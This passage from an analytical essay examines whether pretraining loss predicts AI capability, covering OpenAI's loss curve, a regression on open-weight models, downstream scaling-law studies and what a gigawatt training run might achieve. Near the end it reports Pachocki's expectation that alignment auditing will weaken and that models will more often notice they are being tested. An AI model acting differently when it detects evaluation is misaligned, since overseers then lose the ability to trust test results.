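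The long-run average makes the account plausible. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.26 nat in the four years between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the unreleased model of November 2026, or 0.065 a year. Between GPT-4o and the same November model, it fell by 0.069 a year. A steady improvement of 0.065 a year would have brought OpenAI to the same loss without a bend. On this account, METR's two slopes, 0.022 and 0.156, describe a delay and a recovery.

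Anthropic's curve is a rough comparison, since its pretraining shows no sign of a similar pause. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. In an update added after Kaplan published the curve, METR suggests that part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this from gw's account, but that account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so something besides OpenAI's backlog probably contributed.

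The next year or so should help distinguish the two readings. If OpenAI has been catching up, the decline in its loss should slow towards the long-run average rate, bringing the loss to about 0.67 by November 2027. If the 2026 pace lasts, the loss should reach about 0.58 by then. A slowdown would be harder to interpret than a continued fast decline, because the decline would also slow if the loss were nearing its floor.

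Catching up can't explain why growth in the ECI didn't speed up. A company that recovers two years of lost pretraining progress in nine months should see its models improve faster during those months, unless the same reduction in loss now improves capability less than it used to or other work slowed down. So gw and METR are explaining different things, and both could be right.

### Ivanov's regression on open-weight models

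OpenAI and Anthropic publish a single loss for each base model, measured on private text. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's loss directly. Ivanov, at the research group Aether, used open-weight models to estimate how fast models improve when their loss stays the same.

1. Ivanov collected every reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.
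2. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text and adjusted it so that it didn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens.
3. A linear regression then predicted each model's ECI score from two numbers, its base model's loss L and the release date t of the finished model:

$$\text{ECI} = \beta_0 - \beta_1 L + \beta_2 t$$

The coefficient β₂ is the answer to Ivanov's question. It is the number of points a model gains by coming out a year later with no change in loss. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

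For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for finding the frontier trend to open-weight reasoning models alone. Their frontier rose by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% figure (95% interval 35% to 75%). The other 6.4 points a year are attributed to falling loss.

Loss generally falls over time, so its effect on capability is hard to separate from that of the release date, and with models from a single company this may be impossible. But developers often release a small and a large model in the same month with quite different losses, and comparing them shows how capability varies with loss at a fixed date.

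Loss and date together account for 90% of the variance in ECI scores (R² = 0.90). The fit is good, but it doesn't show that loss alone determines capability, because date contributes about half of the explanatory power. Errors for individual models can also be sizeable. If the 19 scores have a standard deviation of five points, for instance, a typical error would be about 1.6 points, or roughly six weeks of progress at the open-weight frontier's pace of 13.3 points a year.

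DeepSeek built four models on the same base model, so their base loss is identical on any text, and comparing them shows the effect of the date without a regression. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 at 139.7 a month later, an updated V3 at 137.1 in March 2025, and an updated R1 at 142.0 in May. R1's score rose by 2.3 points in a little over four months, a rate of 6.4 points a year. That is close to Ivanov's estimate, but the intervals for the two R1 scores overlap, so the match may be partly luck.

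The regression has several limits.

- With 19 models, a few unusual ones can move the result. Ivanov reports that simple changes to the method made little difference. More drastic ones, such as using models from only one company, changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars every time.
- The date stands in for everything that improved over time, including RL, longer reasoning and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The regression can't say which of these produced the 6.9 points.
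- A linear formula assumes that a year of better post-training adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. If a better base model gains more from the same RL, the formula is wrong in a way that 19 models are unlikely to reveal.
- All of the models reason at length, so the estimate leaves out the one-off gain from the switch to reasoning, which was large.

Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to closed models. OpenAI's scores allow a crude check that also excludes the switch to reasoning. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, OpenAI's ECI score rose by 10.6 points while its loss stayed close to 0.9. That is about three quarters of the frontier's gain of 14 points a year, at the top of Ivanov's interval. This check uses only two models from one company, but it suggests that progress at a fixed loss was, if anything, faster at OpenAI than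 among open-weight models.

Ivanov concludes that capping loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, with a range of 0.35 to 0.75 times the current speed. This might still be worth doing, and Ivanov says halving could even be the right amount. But the estimate describes a period when nobody was under a cap. Lorica notes that companies could reduce the slowdown by getting more out of RL and using the time to find better ways to train. On the other hand, RL on a base model that never improves may run into diminishing returns, and progress would then slow by more than half. Ivanov specifically warns that the trend may not hold in this scenario.

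### Doubts about OpenAI's test set

Everything above about OpenAI takes its loss figures at face value. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. There are a few separate reasons for concern, and they don't all affect the same conclusion.

First, the amount of held-out code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the measured losses are noisy. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.7 nat in either direction, a test set of 100,000 independent tokens gives the average difference a standard error of about 0.002 nat. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the real error would be larger. Noise like this could account for the whole gap between GPT-4o and o3, but not for the drop of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

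A small test set from one company's codebase can also be unrepresentative, and adding more tokens from that codebase wouldn't fix this. Because the set is fixed, it goes out of date. If the code uses a library released in 2025, a model whose training data ends in 2023 has to guess the library's function names, while a newer model may have seen them thousands of times. The newer model's loss would be lower because it knows about more recent software, which is useful but isn't what people usually mean by being more intelligent.

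Ord's more specific objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, while newer models train with more focus on code. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling the amount of data shrinks the part of the loss that comes from limited data by a third. If that part were 0.1 nat for code, and if only code helped to predict code, tripling the code in the training data would lower the loss on code by about 0.03 nat. That is as much as the loss fell from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and it could happen without any improvement on other kinds of text.

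If Ord is right, the lack of a bend in the ECI is much less puzzling. OpenAI's loss would have started falling faster mainly on code, which would have had little effect on an index that draws on many subjects.

Mowshowitz also passes on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched from cl100k, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k for GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. Loss is averaged over tokens, so the same total loss gives a higher average when there are fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. That would be an improvement over GPT-4 of about 0.05 nat, where the chart shows almost none. If the new tokenizer needed more tokens, the chart would understate GPT-4o's loss relative to GPT-4's.

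This matters for the plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and therefore for the slope of 0.022 a year that METR uses as its baseline. A steeper baseline would make the 2026 bend less sharp. But the tokenizer switch happened in 2024, so it can't by itself have created a bend in 2026, and it doesn't affect the comparison among GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if they all use the same tokenizer.

Ivanov addressed most of these problems. The test text was newer than every model's knowledge cutoff, which removes the advantage of having seen newer software. The adjusted loss doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material, using a mix of three datasets for each. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, but correlations were sometimes weaker on single datasets, which is a reason not to rely on one source of text, as OpenAI does.

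The correlation alone is weak evidence against Ord. Ivanov's largest model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a much bigger model will usually predict both code and web text better, whatever the training mix. The stability of the 52% figure is stronger evidence. If newer models had become better at code in particular, their loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on web text. A regression using code loss would then attribute more of the progress to loss and less to the date, so its estimate at fixed loss would be lower than that of a regression using web text loss. Ivanov found little difference between the two estimates.

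So a growing share of code probably hasn't distorted the relation between loss and capability much among open-weight models. We don't know whether the same is true of OpenAI's models, because the company keeps its training mix secret and its engineers may have had stronger reasons to favour code in 2026. OpenAI could test this by publishing its base models' loss per byte on public web text and on public code, both written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Ord's objection would be confirmed if the bend appeared only in code, and much weaker if it appeared in web text too.

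## Whether benchmark scores can be predicted from loss

Ivanov's regression explains the scores of models that already exist. A developer about to pay for a large training run wants to know what the finished model will score, which is harder to predict. To test such forecasts, researchers train a series of small base models with one recipe, fit a formula to their results, and then predict the results of a larger model left out of the fit. These are the most favorable conditions for predicting scores from loss, because the recipe stays the same and there is no post-training.

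The loss of a larger model is fairly easy to forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs from Delphi, an open family of base models, to predict the final loss of seven larger ones. It used a machine-learning model to correct a Chinchilla-style formula, which reduced the average error from 0.149 nat to 0.009 nat. For the largest run, which took 333 times as much computation as any run in the fit, the corrected forecast was off by 0.032 nat. OpenAI's loss fell by about that much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, although the test texts differ.

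The same models' benchmark scores are much harder to forecast. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the score of Delphi's largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K's word problems. The model scored 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law, fitted to the scores of models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's computation, reduced the error only to 12 points.

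### Fitting scores directly to computation

One response is to leave loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy directly to training computation C. They first rescaled the multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. The rescaled accuracy Q then followed

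$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where A and α differ from benchmark to benchmark. This resembles the formula for exact-match success, with the total loss on an answer shrinking towards zero as computation grows. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the computation halves −ln Q, and successive tenfold increases raise a score of 10% to 32%, 56% and 75%.

The researchers fitted the formula to training runs that used up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

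Krajewski and colleagues also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts a loss from computation and then accuracy from that loss. Its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. Measured loss accounted for more than 95% of the variance in measured accuracy, so the link between the two was not the main problem.

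The direct formula applies only under narrow conditions. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, and found that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of computation that depends on the task. The training text also matters, since models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance on mathematics and code.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks where the model writes out an answer and a program checks it. They tested the Pythia models on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH and measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. They fitted it with a similar formula, plus a constant for the part that more computation can't remove.

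Forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of its computation, or about a thirtieth with 10,000 attempts per problem. With few attempts per problem, the fitted irremovable part on GSM8K was about 2, which would mean that no amount of computation could bring the pass rate above e^−2, or 14%. Delphi's largest model has scored almost twice that, so the apparent ceiling probably reflects Pythia's training recipe or the fit, not the difficulty of the problems.

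### Why averages are easier to predict than single tests

Loss predicts an average over many tests better than it predicts any one of them. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three bodies of text. The average share of wrong answers fell with the loss L as

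$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the second term is close to zero, so the error rate stays near ε. Every further drop of a given size multiplies the second term by the same factor, so equal drops bring larger and larger gains. In this range, the formula contradicts the view that small loss gains bring ever smaller practical gains, but the models were small and the tests mostly easy.

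Gadre and colleagues then predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from experiments that used a twentieth of its computation. The table shows the forecast error as a percentage of the model's true error rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
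| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a model gets 25% of questions wrong, an error of 80% means the forecast was 5% or 45%. Forecasts for single tests are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so many of the errors cancel in the average. If 17 forecasts were each off by 20% and the errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 5%. Scores on different tests also rise steeply at different levels of loss, so the average rises more evenly than the score on any one test.

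The very small errors in the last column are partly due to the study's design. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tests from a set of 46 because a small model already scored at least ten points above chance on each. The forecast also depended heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the largest model left in the fit used less than 1/200 of the target model's computation, and the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

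*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined all 46 tests and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, the score got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in the test could matter. For example, CommonsenseQA had an irregular curve in Gadre and colleagues' data but a clean one for another group's models, which were tested on a version with more answer options.

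Two studies of existing base models found a closer link. One used pretraining checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their perplexity strongly predicted few-shot scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, regardless of model size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from many developers on 12 benchmarks. It measured compression in bits per character on text newer than the models' training data and limited every model to the same amount of context.

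Average scores rose almost linearly as compression improved, with a correlation of −0.93 between score and bits per character. Scores were typically 1.9 points from the line for knowledge, 3.1 for mathematics and 4.0 for coding. The straight line is compatible with Gadre and colleagues' exponential, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that loss can predict ability across developers, but they described existing models and didn't forecast new ones. They deliberately left out weakly trained models whose abilities might not have appeared yet, which removes the flat part of any curve. The losses of the general-purpose models were also spread over roughly a tenth of a bit per character. At four characters per token, that is about 0.28 nat per token, or ten times the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A drop as small as that one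 would be hard to distinguish from the scatter around the line.

### How the choice of text changes the forecast

Whether loss predicts benchmark scores depends on both the training text and the text used to measure the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capability if they share the same training data, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. The same was true of Du and colleagues' models, which also shared one training text.

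When models are trained on different data, the relationship between loss and benchmark scores can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. With loss measured on C4, both groups scored the same on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at the same loss. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better. For this reason, *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) used five kinds of text to compare 52 open models.

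Scores can also rise because the training text resembles the benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this resemblance with a quantity like loss, but for a predictor that knows only how often each word occurs in the training text. The better it predicts the words of a benchmark, the closer the training text is to that benchmark. They trained models of three sizes, with up to 3.36 billion parameters, on four bodies of text with the same recipe. On all ten benchmarks, models did better when their training text was closer to the benchmark.

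The four bodies of text also differ in quality, so Kim and colleagues ran a second test within one of them. They ranked its documents by how much each brought the word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of the documents, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost exactly linearly, by about 14 points for each bit the simple predictor improved. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. A developer can therefore raise some scores without using more computation or making the model better in general, and a forecast from general loss would not predict the gain.

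### From log-probability to accuracy

Even when the training text is fixed, loss can change smoothly while benchmark scores change erratically. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the scoring step where this happens on multiple-choice tests. Using five families of open models and 12 benchmarks, they calculated how closely the model's result on each question followed the computation used to train it. They did this at each step of turning probabilities into a score. These are the results for ARC Challenge, a test of school science.

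1. The log-probability of the correct option followed computation closely. On about 90% of questions, the correlation was above 0.75.
2. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options lowered the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%.
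4. Turning the result into a Brier score made little further difference.
5. Turning it into right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

Most of the damage occurs in step 3, when the wrong options enter the calculation. In this made-up example, the larger model gives the correct option twice the probability the smaller one does.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Result |
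|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 5% | 3%, 2%, 1% | 45% | Right |
| Larger | 10% | 15%, 2%, 1% | 36% | Wrong |

The loss on the correct option can fall by 0.69 nat while the model's answer changes from right to wrong, if a wrong option's probability rises enough to overtake the correct one's. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with training computation. This is plausible, because a better model is also better at recognising what an answer might look like. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

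Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the difficulty of predicting benchmark scores from loss. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. Using the Brier score removes some sudden jumps but doesn't solve this problem, because a measure can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

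### Why the flat part of an S-curve doesn't show where it will rise

The forecasts that matter most concern tests on which today's models still score near zero, at the flat start of the S-curve. For a test without a guessing floor, the curve with ceiling u, slope a and difficulty d is

$$\text{score} = \frac{u}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}} \approx u\,e^{-ad}\,e^{ac} \quad \text{when } c \text{ is far below } d$$

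In the flat part, the ceiling and the difficulty appear only in the product u·e^(−ad), so a curve with a fivefold higher ceiling and a suitably higher difficulty gives almost exactly the same scores. Suppose two curves both stand at 0.1% today, one with a ceiling of 20% and the other with a ceiling of 100%. No measurement today could realistically tell them apart, but if capability rises enough to multiply e^(ac) by 1,000, the score will be about 17% on the first curve and 50% on the second.

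A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% still has to estimate the slope from a few correct answers. In this illustration, two models each make 600 attempts at a hard test, and the second is three times the size of the first. The last column extends the fitted curve to a model 64 times the size of the first.

| Correct answers, smaller model | Correct answers, larger model | Forecast for the target model |
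|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% |

The same pair of models could easily produce all three results by chance alone. More attempts would reduce this noise but not the uncertainty about the ceiling.

Errors like this happen with real models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a school mathematics contest. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

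### Ways round the flat part

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning starts to score above chance on a task. They fine-tuned weak models, giving them some extra training on the task. These were partly trained copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. A fine-tuned model starts to score above chance at a higher loss than the same model without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on more examples raises that loss further. The method uses this shift to make the prediction.

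1. The researchers fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, D.
2. They fit the score as a flat line that begins to rise once the loss falls below E, the same shape as Du and colleagues' threshold.
3. They fit a curve to how E changes with D: E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. They extend the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The value of E there is the forecast.

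On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of grammar), the forecasts came within 0.1 nat of the true starting point, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point.

Whether an error of 0.1 nat is small depends on the scale. These models were in a range where the loss still falls quickly with more computation. Under the corrected scaling law, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 0.1 nat would take several hundred times the computation, so an error that large would make the forecast almost useless. The method also estimates only where the score starts to rise, not how high it will go.

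Another way to get information from weak models is to measure the probability they assign to a solution someone else has written. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the formula linking this probability to pass rates kept nearly the same constants even when they fitted it to models with about 100,000 times less computation than the target model. But the forecasts were no more accurate than those based on computation.

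Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured more than the average loss on such solutions. Their measures included how often the model's top guess matched the expert's next token, with extra weight on rare tokens. They used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests that they hadn't used to choose the measures. The rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The models had different post-training, so the 0.36 doesn't show that a base model's loss is a poor guide. But the gain from looking at particular tokens supports the view that an average hides the ones that matter. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the same idea and forecasts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and from earlier scores, without assuming the same shape of curve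 for every task.

Van Adrichem and colleagues kept the original score but made the test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words hidden. They varied how much they gave. With enough help, even models that had scored zero got some answers right, and more help affected scores much as a larger model did. The researchers therefore fitted one S-curve to computation and help together, and used it to estimate the score without help.

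The median forecast error fell from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For Qwen2.5, the forecast that had been off by 88 points was now off by 3. On Delphi, partial solutions didn't help the weakest models enough, so the researchers instead let a stronger model influence each choice of token. A forecast made this way, fitted to models with at most 10^20 FLOP, came within 3 points of the score of the model with 1,000 times as much compute.

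That accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with one run per size for most sizes, and 3.3 points with three runs for every size but the largest. The method has had only one clean test, because Delphi was the only family in the study that its developers had built as a scaling series with a single recipe.

Hints also require a correct solution to every problem. Experts or a stronger model can write these for a benchmark with an answer key, but open problems in mathematics have no known solutions, so the method can't forecast the kind of result that Pachocki associates with a loss of 0.76.

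## What a predicted loss drop at gigawatt scale implies for capability

Researchers in the previous section's studies could check each forecast against an existing model, but a developer planning a much larger run can't. Suppose a developer repeats a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about Ord's figure for GPT-4, with the same recipe and a hundred times the computation. The developer can use the scaling law to predict the new model's loss with a few lines of arithmetic, but the five views differ on what that loss means for capability.

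### What a gigawatt can train in three months

Developers now often describe their sites by power draw. For example, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster as the infrastructure behind the company's Muse models. Converting power into FLOP takes three steps, starting from an estimate that Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size of training runs, gave in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

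1. Nesov equates a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic with about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That fits a run of three months at 40% of the chips' top speed.
2. With cooling and networking, each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A gigawatt therefore supplies about 700,000 of them, which could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in the same three months.
3. H100s are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. This leaves about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

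Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site built today could do more with the same power. Speed also depends on the number format. Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a FLOP count means little unless the developer states the format.

Runs of this size are probably close, if they haven't happened already. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculating that Claude Mythos took around 10^27. Both figures are outsiders' guesses, and the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be used to check them because the curves plot loss against date.

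### The predicted drop

With 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP trains a model with √(C/120) parameters. The smaller run therefore trains 408 billion parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens, and the larger one trains 4.1 trillion parameters on 82 trillion tokens. The predicted losses for both runs come from the original formula by Hoffmann and colleagues and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

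| | Original formula | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.835 | 1.904 |
| Loss at 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.763 | 1.857 |
| Drop in nats | 0.072 (3.9%) | 0.047 (2.5%) |
| Share of the reducible loss removed | 50% | 56% |
| Probability of one average token | 1.07 times higher | 1.05 times higher |
| Probability of a 1,000-token text | about 10^31 times higher | about 10^20 times higher |

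The two versions differ by a factor of about 10^11 on the probability of the whole text, which is a good reason not to rely much on such estimates. They agree much more closely on the share of the reducible loss that the larger run removes, which is about half.

Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Changing the ratio of tokens to parameters has little effect on the predicted loss drop, which depends more on the supply of text and the starting point.

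| Assumption | Drop, original formula | Drop, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.072 | 0.047 |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 tokens per parameter | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| 20 at the start, then no new text | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 20, but starting from 10^26 FLOP | 0.041 | 0.026 |

In the fourth row, the developer has only the original 8.2 trillion tokens and puts all the extra computation into a bigger model, so the loss drops by only about 0.035 nat. Reusing the text wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Patel and Han cite evidence that many passes over a small, carefully filtered collection work worse than training on a larger, rougher one. They also don't know how far synthetic text can stretch the supply. The problem with the third row is that it needs about 800 trillion tokens.

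All of these figures come from extrapolating the formula far beyond its data. No run in the fit can have used more than about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the gigawatt run is at least 40,000 times larger. On Delphi, an extrapolation by a factor of 333 missed the true loss by 0.032 nat even after correction, and an error that large would be about half the drop predicted here.

The formula also describes 2022 methods. Today's large models are usually mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, so it isn't obvious what N should be. Some methods also help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the mixture-of-experts design saves 10% of the computation at 10^20 FLOP but has the same effect as using four times the computation at 10^25. A law fitted to small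 runs would miss a gain like that, so the real drop could well be larger than 0.07.

### Which tasks would jump

If jumps in capability come from how tasks are scored, they depend on the loss on the answer rather than the overall predicted drop of 0.07 nat. For a sum or a word problem, nearly all of the loss on the answer is reducible.

If it halves, as the reducible loss on ordinary text does, each success rate becomes its square root.

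| Success before | Success after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 32% | 22 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The biggest jumps come on questions that the smaller model gets right about a quarter of the time. For a 50-token answer, that success rate corresponds to an average loss of only 0.028 nat per token. One-word answers that the model already gets right 95% of the time would improve to about 97.5%, which is too small a change to notice. Scores on a saturated test like MMLU would also barely change. A task that requires thousands of correct tokens in a row could become a thousand times more likely to succeed and still fail on almost every attempt.

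These gains depend on every question being equally hard for the model, and they mostly disappear if the errors cluster on some of the questions. In the earlier example of 50-token answers with an average loss of 0.05 nat, halving the loss raises the score from 8% to 29% if the errors are spread evenly, but only from 50% to 54% if they all fall on half of the questions.

On this view, any sharp break between the two models should also shrink if researchers give partial credit for the same answers.

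### Whether the drop reaches the tokens that matter

The calculation above simply assumes that the loss on answers halves. On the decisive-token view, this is exactly what the average can't tell us.

The original formula predicts that the larger model's total loss over a 1,000-token text will be 72 nats lower than the smaller model's. If ten of the tokens are decisive and the smaller model gives each of them a probability of 10%, raising all ten to 80% would lower the loss by 20.8 nats, which is 29% of the predicted reduction (or 44% of the 47 nats predicted by the refit). The chance of getting all ten right would rise from one in ten billion to 11%. If the reduction is instead spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, each decisive token goes from 10% to 10.7%, and the chance of getting all ten right only doubles.

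The same drop in loss could bring a new ability, no visible change, or something in between, and we can't tell from the scaling law which of these a gigawatt run would produce.

### Whether the run would cross a threshold

Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's code. The predicted drop of 0.07 for a gigawatt run applies to general text and the Chinchilla tokenizer, so subtracting it from the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model doesn't show that such a run would get below this range. It is safer to carry over only the share of the reducible loss that extra computation removes, which is about 30% for a tenfold increase and 50% for a hundredfold one. The resulting estimate depends on the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, which is unknown.

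| Assumed floor on OpenAI's code | Loss after 100 times the computation | Loss after 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.641 | 0.677 |
| 0.60 | 0.666 | 0.692 |
| 0.65 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| 0.68 | 0.706 | 0.716 |

A tenfold increase in computation would be enough to enter the window if the floor is 0.60, but even a hundredfold increase would not be enough if it is 0.68. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation the November model took, so we don't know which column a gigawatt run belongs in. If that model already took 10^27 FLOP, a gigawatt run would not enter the window with either floor.

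Flat benchmark scores wouldn't count against this view, because today's benchmarks may not test the new abilities. Pachocki also expects current methods of alignment auditing to work less well and models to notice more often that they are being tested, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). These side effects are easier to check for than an unnamed ability, and they would matter even if the new abilities were modest.

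The window doesn't apply to a run by Anthropic. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

### What post-training adds

People who think post-training matters more would ask what RL the developer applies to the new base model. The table shows how much RL can change the results, using the simple model from earlier in which RL multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. It takes the same problems as before and applies a factor of 100 to both base models.

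| Success of the smaller base model | Success of the larger base model | Smaller model after RL | Larger model after RL | Gap after RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% | 9 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 92% | 41 |
| 10% | 32% | 92% | 98% | 6 |
| 25% | 50% | 97% | 99% | 2 |

RL shifts the main benefit of extra pretraining to much harder problems. Without RL, the extra pretraining helps most on problems that the smaller model solves a quarter of the time. With RL, both models solve nearly all of those, and the big difference is on problems that the smaller base model solves once in 10,000 attempts. A developer that tested only the base models would see a gain of just one percentage point on these harder problems and might wrongly conclude that the run had failed.

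But computation used for pretraining isn't available for RL. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because developers need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A gigawatt site is therefore unlikely to spend three months on a single pretraining run. How companies divide their computing power is becoming a public question, and it is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

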